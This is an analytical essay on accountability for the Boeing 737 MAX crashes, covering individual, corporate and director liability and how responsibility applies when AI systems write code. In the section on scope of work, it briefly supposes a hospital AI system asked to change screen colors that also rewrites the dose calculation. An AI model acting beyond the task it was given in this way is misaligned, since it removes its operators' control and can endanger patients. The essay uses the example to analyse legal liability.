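Fines did not make Boeing especially careful either. In 2021 it promised the FAA that it would do more to keep nonconforming aircraft from reaching certification, and two years later it delivered an aircraft without the bolts in its door plug. The slat-track penalties, roughly $30,000 an aircraft, were probably too small to change how a company of Boeing's size behaved. Fining suppliers similar amounts would probably not have changed much.

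A narrower duty for suppliers would be more useful. The law could require any company that learns a part has failed a safety test to tell the integrator and the FAA immediately and directly. Boeing would then have heard about the slat tracks in early July 2018, before it certified any of the 311 aircraft, instead of in September. This would have removed any excuse for certifying the first 61, but it would not have dealt with the other 250, which Boeing certified after rejecting the parts.

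## The responsibility of individual engineers, managers and the company

The FAA fined Boeing over the slat tracks without naming anyone who had approved the aircraft. But a company acts only through people. Particular engineers designed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, managers approved its larger limit, and somebody decided not to tell airlines about the missing AOA Disagree alert. Prosecutors have tried only one person over the 737 MAX, a pilot who had not designed any of the aircraft, and the jury acquitted him.

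### Many hands

Many officials contribute to a government policy in different ways, so it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is in charge or to blame everyone together. He argued instead for judging each person by what they did and what they could have done.

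Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, extended the argument to companies. A person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Suppose three officers must each check a ferry's life jackets before it sails, and each signs the form without looking, assuming the other two will look. The jackets are rotten, the ferry sinks and people drown. Any one officer could have prevented the deaths, so each helped cause them. None can use the others' carelessness as an excuse, because the same excuse would then clear all three. Their ignorance does not excuse them either, because they did not know the jackets were rotten only because they had not looked.

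Senior managers rarely know the details, so their main excuse is ignorance. Under Thompson's fairly strict standard, not foreseeing a particular mistake doesn't excuse executives if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because the company rewarded people for finishing quickly. "I had no choice" is also a weaker excuse than it sounds, since it usually means the person disliked all the options.

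Even so, Thompson accepts that an organization can do more harm than the sum of its members' faults would explain. The remedy is to give named people the job of finding and correcting the organization's weaknesses, so that they can be blamed for the next failure if they neglect that job.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996 and added three more barriers to accountability: the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning a product while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisited all four barriers for machine learning.

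The last of these hardly applies to the MAX. Software companies often disclaim liability in terms that users accept, but passengers accepted no such terms for MCAS, and Boeing was liable to their families. The habit of talking about bugs fits better. Nissenbaum used the word for errors in design as well as in code, and she complained that it makes a mistake sound like something nobody caused. When Boeing first said that the AOA Disagree alert had not worked as intended, it did not mention the people who had written, tested or accepted the software.

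People also blame the computer when they say that MCAS crashed the two aircraft. MCAS did move the tail, but Nissenbaum compared blaming the computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. MCAS did what Boeing's engineers had specified, so blame for what it did leads back to them.

### Who knew what about MCAS

The problem of many hands is the most important barrier here, and the MAX is a harder case than the ferry because the ferry's three officers all neglected the same check, while at Boeing different people knew about different parts of the danger. The public record does not show that anyone put those parts together before the Lion Air crash.

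According to the House committee's records, a test pilot found in 2012 that a slow response to MCAS would be catastrophic. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. In December 2015 an engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether a single failed AOA sensor could cause trouble for MCAS. Boeing raised MCAS's limit three months later, and Michael Teal, the chief project engineer for the MAX, approved the change. Teal told the committee's investigators that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor.

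Several people meet the causal condition for responsibility. If the engineers who reviewed the hazard ratings in 2016 had raised the rating for MCAS, the extra analysis might well have exposed its reliance on a single sensor. If Teal had asked how many sensors MCAS used, somebody could have answered in a minute. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a crash seldom results from one error, but this does not excuse the people who made the errors.

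The condition about ignorance is harder to judge. The 2016 reviewers knew the new limit and how Boeing expected pilots to respond. They had the best chance of seeing the problem, and their job was to look for it. Their assumptions about pilots were wrong, but many others in the industry shared them, so the case for blaming the reviewers personally is only moderately strong. It would be much stronger if one of them had known about the 2012 test, which was direct evidence that a trained pilot could respond too slowly.

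If Thompson's standard is right, Teal's ignorance is harder to excuse. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training. Managers who knew about such pressures should have expected that employees might play down anything that made the aircraft seem new. A chief project engineer can't check every requirement, but Teal should have asked a few basic questions about software that moves the tail without a command from the pilot.

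None of this would make any one person responsible for 346 deaths. Each person can fairly be blamed for something smaller, such as leaving a rating unchanged or approving a design without understanding it. This is more accurate than blaming a single culprit, though it may seem inadequate, and it gives other engineers and managers a better idea of what to do differently.

Accident investigators avoid blaming individuals because they want people to speak freely. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 also declined to judge individuals, and Thompson argues that a report that leaves individuals out is a poor guide for future decision-makers. Both concerns are reasonable, which is a good argument for having a separate body assign blame. For the MAX, that job fell mainly to prosecutors, but many serious mistakes are not crimes.

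### The pilot and the chief executive

Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, dealt with the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. The group had learned about MCAS when the system was meant only for unusual high-speed maneuvers. In November 2016 Forkner was flying a simulator when MCAS came on at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct the FAA's understanding, and in January 2017 he asked the group to leave MCAS out of its report. It did, and airlines based their manuals and training on that report.

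A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021. Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal court in Fort Worth dismissed two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts, leaving four counts of wire fraud. Prosecutors argued that Forkner had deceived the FAA and so cheated airlines that bought the aircraft without knowing what they were getting. His lawyers replied that his message was about a malfunctioning simulator, that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the larger limit, and that the government was looking for a scapegoat. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him on all four counts after deliberating for less than two hours.

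Jurors do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show that they believed Forkner's whole account. They may have thought he was confused, or that he misled the FAA but was not trying to take money from airlines. The word "unknowingly" probably helped him, because it suggested that his earlier statements to the FAA were honest. It does not explain why he failed to correct them afterwards, which is the strongest criticism of him. Still, he had no part in choosing the sensor or the limit, and it would have been strange if he alone had gone to prison over them.

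Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive during both crashes, faced a civil case. In September 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, announced that he would pay $1 million and Boeing $200 million to settle charges that they had misled the public. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing had called the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", although an internal review had already found that MCAS was a safety problem and the company had begun to redesign it. After the second crash, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that there had been no gap in the certification process, even though he knew of information that cast doubt on this.

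The SEC found that Boeing and Muilenburg had both acted negligently, and neither admitted nor denied the findings. Boeing had dismissed Muilenburg in December 2019, and he left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. His penalty was less than 2 percent of that amount.

Forkner and Muilenburg were both accused of making misleading statements about the aircraft, and neither case concerned its design. This is partly because a false statement is easier to prove, since it has a speaker, a date and a text, whereas a bad design emerges from hundreds of meetings and documents in which most people were doing roughly what their colleagues expected.

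### When carelessness becomes a personal legal problem

No design engineer has faced criminal charges over MCAS. Engineers who do careless work can in principle be sued for negligence. A victim would have to prove that the engineer owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent engineer, and caused the harm as a result. Engineers remain liable for their own carelessness even when they work for a company.

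Victims rarely sue engineers, because an employer is liable for careless work that its employees do as part of their jobs and has far more money. A product liability claim against the company is easier still. Executives are generally liable only for wrongs they took part in, which is why the claims against Muilenburg and his successor failed in 2025.

Criminal liability requires more, because prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person committed an offense defined by statute, usually with a particular state of mind. In most states, involuntary manslaughter requires recklessness or gross negligence, not just ordinary carelessness. A driver who hits a pedestrian while glancing at the radio may only have been careless, but one who does so while racing through a school zone for fun was probably reckless.

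The engineers who rated an MCAS failure as Major seem closer to the first driver, because they wrongly but sincerely believed that pilots would cope, and so were not consciously ignoring the danger. Jurisdiction would also have been an obstacle to a manslaughter charge, because the federal manslaughter law applies only in places under special federal jurisdiction, and the aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

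Congress could make such cases easier to prosecute. A federal law on deaths at sea already allows prosecutors to charge a ship's crew for ordinary negligence. A similar law for aircraft designers might make some of them more careful, but it would probably make many more reluctant to write down their doubts. Aviation safety depends on people continuing to send emails like the one in which an engineer asked about the single sensor in 2015.

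### Licenses and the duty to object

Doctors can lose their license for bad work even if nobody sues them, but most American aerospace engineers don't have a license. Each state licenses professional engineers, who must pass exams and gain experience before they can approve work such as the plans for a public building. But most states have an industrial exemption for engineers who work on their own employer's products. In Washington, where Boeing designed the MAX, the exemption covers a company's employees as long as the company is not in the business of selling engineering services to the public.

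The usual justification is that other people already check a manufacturer's products. The FAA approves an aircraft's design and the manufacturer is liable for its defects, whereas someone who hires an engineer to design a retaining wall may have no protection besides the engineer's license. A general license would also be weak evidence that an engineer understood flight controls.

The argument is weaker when the other checks fail. After gas explosions near Boston killed a man in 2018, the NTSB recommended that states end the exemption for work on gas networks, so that a licensed engineer would have to approve the plans. A similar rule for aircraft might have required an engineer to sign the MCAS safety assessment and stake their career on it. That engineer would have had good reason to check that the assessment covered the larger limit, and good grounds to refuse a manager who wanted to rush.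 But an engineer who trusted the Major rating would have signed anyway, so a license would have helped mainly with the outdated document and much less with the mistaken assumption about pilots.

Professional codes require engineers to put public safety first. Under the National Society of Professional Engineers' code, engineers whose judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify their employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". The code binds the society's members, and licensing boards enforce similar rules against license holders. Engineers who are neither members nor licensed can treat the code as good advice, but nobody enforces it against them.

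Curtis Ewbank's experience at Boeing shows how hard the advice can be to follow. Ewbank worked on flight deck systems during the MAX's development, when some engineers wanted to add synthetic airspeed, a feature of Boeing's 787 that calculates the aircraft's speed from other data and can help detect a faulty sensor. According to Ewbank, managers rejected it more than once because of its cost and because pilots might need more training. He left in 2015 and later returned. In 2019, after both crashes, he filed an internal ethics complaint, writing that management had been "more concerned with cost and schedule than safety or quality". He took his concerns to a Senate committee in 2020.

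Ewbank acknowledged that nobody could be certain that synthetic airspeed would have prevented the accidents. The code's requirement was also less clear in 2014 than it may seem in hindsight, because the previous 737 did not have the feature and FAA rules did not require it. Ewbank could show only that the aircraft would be safer with it. If engineers reported every rejected improvement to the FAA, the agency would soon stop paying attention. If he had known that MCAS would push the nose down because of one bad sensor, he would have had a much stronger case for going outside the company.

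The decision also depends on what happens to people who speak up. The 2020 Act extended federal whistleblower protection explicitly to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. A programmer at Collins who reports a dangerous requirement to the FAA now has a legal remedy if the company retaliates. This is an improvement, although getting a job back through a lawsuit is slow.

### The criminal case against Boeing

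Prosecutors had more success against the company, though it was limited. In US law a company is criminally liable for what its employees do as part of their jobs, at least partly for its benefit. In 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, which can include using deceit to obstruct a federal agency's work. They accused Boeing of deceiving the FAA through two technical pilots, not of designing a dangerous system, so showing that MCAS was safe would not have been a defense.

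In January 2021, the Justice Department filed the charge together with a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing admitted responsibility for the two employees' acts, and prosecutors agreed to drop the case if it complied with the agreement for three years. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, about $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the families of the dead. The penalty matched Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training for MAX pilots. That calculation makes sense for a fraud about training, but it had little to do with the deaths.

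Boeing's admission and Forkner's acquittal are less contradictory than they look, because the jury considered a different charge with a different victim, and a company's admission does not prove an employee's guilt. Boeing also had reasons to sign the agreement that had little to do with its chances at trial. The agreement kept the company out of court and blamed the offense on two employees, and in it prosecutors stated that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it.

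The families had no say in this. When a representative of the Ethiopian Airlines families contacted the Justice Department in February 2020, officials incorrectly replied that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. They later apologized and blamed a miscommunication. In October 2022, according to the chronology in the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, O'Connor ruled that relatives of the dead were crime victims because the conspiracy had directly harmed them. He reasoned that the FAA would have required better training if Boeing had been honest, and that better-trained crews would have survived.

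In 2023 O'Connor wrote that Boeing's offense "may properly be considered the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", as Insurance Journal reported. This is the closest any court has come to linking the fraud to the deaths. The remark was about the deception, which was deadly because the pilots were unprepared, and was not a finding about the design of MCAS.

O'Connor still refused to set the agreement aside, and in December 2023 the Fifth Circuit held that the families had appealed too early. The three-year agreement ended on 7 January 2024, two days after the door plug came off the Alaska Airlines flight. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper program for preventing and detecting fraud, which revived the original charge.

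In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a second $243.6 million, spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor for three years. O'Connor rejected the deal on 5 December 2024. He objected to terms that brought diversity policies into the choice of the monitor and gave the court too small a role in supervising Boeing. He also found it unclear how Boeing had breached the first agreement, although the government had been monitoring the company for three years.

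The families who had wanted a tougher deal ended up with one that was weaker in important ways. After the change of administration, prosecutors dropped their demand for a guilty plea, and on 29 May 2025 they signed a two-year non-prosecution agreement with Boeing. It was worth about $1.1 billion, but only about a fifth of that was a fine:

| Part of the 2025 agreement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fund for the victims' families, divided evenly per victim | $444.5 million |
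| New criminal fine | $243.6 million |
| Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programs | $455 million |

The fund came to about $1.28 million for each person who died, on top of what the families had obtained in civil cases. The fine and compliance spending were the same as in the rejected plea deal, but Boeing avoided a conviction and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having a monitor imposed on it.

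The Justice Department's main argument was that a jury might acquit Boeing and leave it with no further punishment. Forkner's acquittal made this a reasonable concern, but the case against Boeing was much stronger than the case against him, since the company had admitted the facts in 2021 and been willing to plead guilty in 2024. Prosecutors also said that the families of 110 victims either supported resolving the case before trial or did not oppose the deal. Nearly 100 families opposed it, and more than a dozen relatives spoke against it at a hearing in September 2025 (Yamat and Stengle, 2025, *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge*).

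On 6 November 2025 O'Connor, the judge who knew the case best, dismissed it despite thinking the result was wrong. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" to keep passengers safe, but he held that he could not block it merely because he disagreed with the prosecutors about the public interest, since they had given reasons and had not acted in bad faith. There is a good reason for this limit, because a judge who could force prosecutors to continue a case would in effect be running the prosecution.

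The families appealed again, but on 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit refused to reopen the case. It held that their complaint about the 2021 agreement was moot (no longer a live dispute) because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. It also found that prosecutors had consulted the families properly about the 2025 agreement. The court held that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to decide whether the dismissal was in the public interest.

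The families' challenge was therefore too early in 2023 and too late by 2026. They asked the full court to review the decision, arguing that it let corporate defendants exploit a loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The argument has some force, since Boeing's failure to keep its promises put the agreement beyond challenge. But the breach also exposed Boeing to prosecution again, so it would have been a poor strategy for escaping the case. The court refused a rehearing in May 2026 (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*), which left the families with a petition to the Supreme Court, which accepts very few cases. The Justice Department can still revive the charge if Boeing breaches the 2025 agreement.

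### The directors

Boeing's directors approved the company's strategy and appointed its executives, but prosecutors did not charge them in the criminal case. Shareholders sued them in derivative suits, which are brought on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company.

Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty to oversee the company. They are liable for failing in that duty only if they acted in bad faith, either by making no real effort to set up a way for the board to hear about serious risks, or by consciously ignoring the risks reported to them. Gross negligence is not enough, so a director who reads the safety reports and badly misjudges them is not liable, but one who knows that there should be reports and never asks for any may be.

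In September 2021 the court ruled that the first suit, over the two MAX crashes, met this standard well enough for the main claim against the directors to proceed. The shareholders alleged that before the Lion Air crash the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss safety. The two sides signed a settlement in November 2021, and Boeing received $237.5 million from the directors' insurers. The settlement also covered changes to the board, including a safety committee, at least three directors with relevant expertise and a separate chair and chief executive.

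These changes made the next suit much harder to win. Pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued 25 current and former directors and officers over the door plug, alleging that the board had ignored dozens of warnings. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on 13 August 2026. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The directors had received reports on Spirit's faulty fuselages, repairs done out of sequence, poor record-keeping and pressure on the FAA's representatives, along with management's plans to address each problem.

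The shareholders thought this proved the directors had known about the danger. Zurn thought it showed the directors had been paying attention, and found that none of the reports had put them on notice of continuing violations of the law or a serious threat to the company. Under Delaware law, directors are not liable "merely because a general risk materialized".

The shareholders' reading is understandable, since the door plug came off after a repair to a faulty Spirit fuselage, and nobody had properly recorded that repair. But when a board hears that managers are working on many problems, it cannot easily tell which one is about to cause an accident. If such reports were enough to make directors liable, some boards might prefer not to receive them.

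The ruling may instead encourage boards to collect reports mainly to protect themselves. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* interprets the ruling as making oversight claims harder to bring; *Caremark* is the 1996 Delaware case that established such claims. A separate federal suit over what Boeing told investors about safety was still pending, though an appeals court had dealt it a serious setback nine days before Zurn's decision.

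Insurers paid the first settlement, so the directors' own money was never at much risk. The safety committee was a more useful result of the suit, and it meets Thompson's condition that named people should watch over the organization. The committee reviewed the door plug accident within a day, but it had not previously found the problem with removal records that led to the bolts being left out.

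## Does a company keep its duty when AI writes the code?

Boeing had to answer to the families for MCAS although Collins wrote the code. Companies now give much of this kind of work to AI systems, and there is a short argument that the change makes no difference to who must answer for the result:

1. The duty to victims and regulators falls on the company that makes and sells the product.
2. The company keeps this duty when it gives the work to a contractor.
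3. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can be at most a tool.
4. The duty therefore stays with the company when an AI system writes the code.

The conclusion is right for airliners and probably for most products people buy. But two of the premises are too broad, and the public can lose other protections even if a company keeps its duty.

### Testing the premises

The first premise fits product liability law and the FAA's rules well. A family suing over a defective aircraft doesn't have to show whose mistake made it defective, and the FAA requires the certificate holder to make sure the aircraft matches the approved design, wherever the parts came from. Neither rule depends on how the manufacturer got its code.

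But much software is not part of anything a company sells. A hospital may write its own program to calculate drug doses, and a city may write one to time its traffic lights. Someone hurt by such a program will often have to prove negligence, which depends on how carefully the organization behaved, so the way it produced the code matters a good deal.

The second premise is true of companies that sell products and of anyone with a non-delegable duty. It is false as a general rule, since a family that hires a moving company is normally not liable for the driver's carelessness. Under the third premise, a company cannot treat its AI system like the moving company, even though the system worked out for itself how to write the code. The rule on independent contractors leaves the victim with a claim against the contractor, but an AI system cannot own money or be sued.

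An AI system's lack of legal personhood doesn't make it "at most a tool". A dog is not a legal person either, but the law has special rules for dangerous animals and can make their owners strictly liable. Legislators could write similar rules for AI, though a person or a company would still have to pay.

Legislators could also make AI systems legal persons, as companies already are. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Christian List has argued that some AI systems may be similar enough to group agents, such as companies, to bear a form of moral and legal responsibility. This is a serious objection to the third premise, but hiring Collins, a legal person with money and engineers, did not relieve Boeing of its duty. Using an AI system with the legal status of a company would not relieve Boeing either, so for products the first two premises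 are enough.

Legal personhood for AI would matter more where the rule on independent contractors applies, and there it could hurt victims. A company could give its riskiest work to an AI "person" that owned nothing, leaving victims to sue the AI instead of the company.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

One company has already tried to avoid responsibility for its AI system. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but Air Canada would not refund the difference between the regular and reduced fares. One of its representatives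 admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal called the airline's chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website" and saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another.

In this case, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to amount to a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. People often attribute that claim to the airline itself, as the law firm Baker Botts does in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*. The airline's actual argument was broader and worse, because it would also have covered the staff who answer its phones.

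The decision supports the third premise less strongly than its fame suggests. Air Canada did not explain its argument and gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so nobody argued the point properly. The tribunal also found the airline negligent for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, rather than holding it automatically liable for the chatbot's mistake. An airline with evidence of thorough testing might have had a better defense, although the tribunal also wrote that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its site.

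### Employee, contractor or tool

An AI system that writes code does work that an employee or a contractor used to do, but the law treats it more like a tool. The differences affect victims and also affect the chance of catching a mistake early:

| | Employee | Independent contractor | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can a victim sue? | The employer, and in principle the employee | The contractor, and also its customer if the customer sold the product or had a non-delegable duty | The company that used the tool |
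| Who can object to a bad instruction? | The employee | The contractor's engineers and managers | Only the people using the tool |
| Who can face discipline? | The employee | The contractor, which can lose its customer, and its staff | Only the people using the tool |
| Who has money to pay? | Mainly the employer | Both companies and their insurers | The company that used the tool |

The maker of a defective tool may also be liable, but whether this applies to companies that supply AI systems is a separate question.

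The second row fits AI least well. Unlike a hammer, an AI system can report that a requirement looks dangerous. But the report goes to the people who gave the instruction, who can ignore it without anyone else knowing. An employee who gets no answer can go to a more senior manager or to the FAA.

Disciplining an AI system is harder still. Baker Botts quotes the line "A computer can never be held accountable" from a 1979 IBM training manual. A company can correct or replace an AI system that makes mistakes, which may prevent the next one, and some systems will acknowledge an error and explain it. But an AI system has no job or license to lose, so the threat of discipline can't make it more careful, as it can with an employee.

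The first row doesn't show an important legal difference. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if its managers did nothing wrong. Suppose a hospital programmer writing dosing software carelessly confuses milligrams with micrograms. A colleague reviews the code with reasonable care but misses the error, and a patient dies of an overdose. The hospital is liable because its programmer was careless.

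Suppose an AI system makes the same error, and the reviewer again misses it despite taking reasonable care. The AI system has no legal duty of care, so it can't breach one. The patient's family would have to show that the hospital was careless in choosing the system, instructing it or checking the code. If the hospital took reasonable care in all three, the family may have no claim.

Outside product liability, then, replacing programmers with AI could reduce a company's liability. This is strange, because the patient has suffered the same harm from the same error. Courts could avoid that outcome by holding the organization liable if a person would have been careless to write the same code. Companies might object to paying for mistakes they could not reasonably have prevented, but they already do that when their employees are careless.

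If AI were treated like an employee, a company might argue that the AI had acted outside the scope of its work, since employers are normally not liable for what employees do outside that scope. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a California bill on AI by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, raises the question of whether the owners of a rogue AI system would try to use this rule. For instance, a hospital might ask an AI system to change the colors on a screen, and the system might also rewrite the dose calculation. Saying that it never asked for that change would be a poor excuse, since the hospital gave the system access to the dose calculation and then used the altered program.

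### MCAS without Collins

Airline passengers can rely on product liability, so the hospital's advantage would not have helped Boeing. Suppose Boeing gives the MCAS requirements to an AI system instead of Collins, and the system writes code that does exactly what Collins's code did. The code passes Boeing's tests against the requirements, the FAA approves the aircraft, and the two crashes happen as before.

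Boeing's legal position would have been almost the same if an AI system had written the MCAS code. MCAS would have had the same design defect, Boeing would still have held the type certificate, and prosecutors could have brought the same criminal charge. Arguing that the AI system had written the code by itself would have done little to help Boeing, because the danger was in the requirements, which Boeing wrote.

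The families would have had one fewer defendant, which would have mattered to them mainly if Boeing had been unable to pay. Boeing would also have had no claim against Collins for a share of any damages.

If an AI system had written the code instead of Collins, the public would have lost the protection of having engineers at a second company read Boeing's requirements. Collins engineers asked Boeing about the requirement for the AOA Disagree alert when it was unclear. An AI system might have asked too, or it might have chosen one reading and carried on. Collins also had legal reasons to speak up about an obviously dangerous requirement, and federal law now protects its employees if they report one. An AI system has no legal liability or job, so neither the legal reasons nor the protection would apply to it.

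The House committee relied on Collins's records for much of the alert's history. Boeing had publicly pointed to the supplier's software, so Collins had good reason to give its side. If an AI system had written the alert, the history of the code would mostly have been in Boeing's files. Boeing would have decided which records to keep, and no supplier would have had an interest in correcting Boeing's account.

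The second company's contribution is easy to exaggerate, since there is no public evidence that anyone at Collins objected to the single sensor or the larger limit, and Collins itself introduced the fault in the alert. An AI system might have done better in some ways. If told to compare each new set of MCAS requirements with the safety analysis, it could have reported that the analysis still covered only the old values. But Boeing would have had to ask for the comparison and act on the result, whereas a concern raised at Collins would have reached managers who did not work for Boeing and were not responsible for delivering the MAX on time.

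In 2019 Boeing could truthfully say that the software Collins delivered had linked the alert to the indicator. If Boeing's own staff had used an AI system to make that change, Boeing would have had to explain its own mistake, because no supplier would have delivered the software.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

When a plaintiff alleges that AI harmed them, California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The defendant can still use any other defense, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

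The California Legislature acted before a court had to decide whether the defense would work. Its *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the staff analysis for the final Assembly vote, called the bill "largely preemptive". The privacy committee's staff had cited *Moffatt* and doubted that the defense would have succeeded even without the bill. Supporters did not want to wait for the courts. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a sponsor of the bill, complained that courts had taken 25 years to apply ordinary product liability law to Amazon's marketplace.

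The analysis for the final vote illustrates the rule with an imaginary company, XYZ Corp., which sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, XYZ skips some recommended tests, including those for construction zones. A car reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping and injures a pedestrian. Under section 1714.46, XYZ can't argue that the AI's decision to accelerate was an independent cause of the accident. It can argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override. The pedestrian still has to prove that XYZ's design or testing was careless, or bring a claim that doesn't require carelessness.

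TechNet, a technology industry group, argued that the bill risked imposing strict liability because it would keep defendants from arguing about foreseeability and user error. The worry was reasonable for the early version, which banned the defense without mentioning any others. The Senate then added the list of arguments defendants can still make, which answers most of the objection. Baker Botts also concluded that the law does not create strict liability.

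The legislative staff wrote that the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably. But the final text, as amended, lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability. A company therefore can't argue that the AI caused the harm on its own, but apparently it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did. Courts will have to decide when the second argument merely restates the first. A sensible test would be whether the evidence concerns the company's own conduct, such as the tests it ran and the warnings it received, or only how independently the AI behaved.

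It is also unclear how the section applies when AI only wrote the code. California defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. MCAS followed fixed rules, so it would probably not count as AI even if an AI system had written it. For the section to apply, a plaintiff would have to allege that the AI that wrote the code had caused the harm. The company would then have "used" AI and couldn't argue that the AI had introduced the fault by itself. If the plaintiff claimed only that the product was defective, the section might not apply. But the plaintiff wouldn't need it, because a company can't defend against that claim by arguing that someone or something else wrote the code.

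The section probably also stops a jury from assigning part of the fault to an AI system, since it preserves evidence only about the fault of a "person or entity". This could matter when each defendant pays only for its own share, because nobody would pay any share assigned to the AI. But it would not help the family in the hospital example, who would still have to prove that the hospital was careless.

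No published court decision appears to have applied section 1714.46 yet. One might come from the twelve cases against OpenAI that the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, for instance by reinforcing delusions. Since the cases were pending by February, many of the events must have happened before the section took effect, so the court might first have to decide whether the section applies to them.

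OpenAI has used a different defense in a Florida lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known about the attack in advance and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. California's section would not obviously bar this argument even if it applied in Florida, because the argument is about OpenAI's knowledge and duties.

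### Can there be liability with nobody to blame?

The best-known argument that learning machines affect responsibility, Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), is much older than AI coding systems. It starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do.

Matthias argued that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine gives the operator control by telling them what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down their house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles shouldn't explode. When a machine keeps learning, the manufacturer can no longer fully tell the operator what it will do. Matthias imagined an elevator system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and strands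 an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since the sale. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold either responsible and that society would not give up such machines, and he called the result a responsibility gap.

AI-written code for an aircraft doesn't fit this description very well. The AI system may have learned to write code in ways nobody fully understands, but the finished code stays the same until someone changes it, and engineers can read and test it before the aircraft flies. The closest case in Matthias's paper is genetic programming, in which a computer generates many programs and keeps the ones that work best. He thought this put a layer of "machine-generated code" between programmers and their product,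 and that they could not check this code for errors. That is too pessimistic about programs that people can read, although reading them may be slow.

Matthias considered having a human expert check each result of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, but rejected this because the machine was meant for places with no expert. An aircraft manufacturer has experts, or can hire them. If it uses AI to produce more code than its experts can check, it has lost control by its own choice, and the people who made that choice can fairly take the blame for it. Matthias came close to this point in a footnote, where he allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without properly warning of the danger.

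There could still be faults for which nobody deserves blame. For example, a company's engineers might give an AI system sound requirements, check its code thoroughly and test it for months, and a fault that appears only in very rare conditions could still cause a crash. Matthias treated moral and legal responsibility together, and concluded that the manufacturer could be neither blamed nor liable. His conclusion about liability doesn't follow, because a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product whether or not it could have controlled the machine.

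Conversely, there can be a gap in liability even when people deserve blame. In the case of MCAS, several people at Boeing deserve some blame for what they did or failed to ask, but none of the engineers has faced a criminal charge. The hospital example has both gaps, because nobody was careless and the family may recover nothing. The gap in liability does more practical harm, and legislators or judges can close it without deciding whether anybody was at fault.

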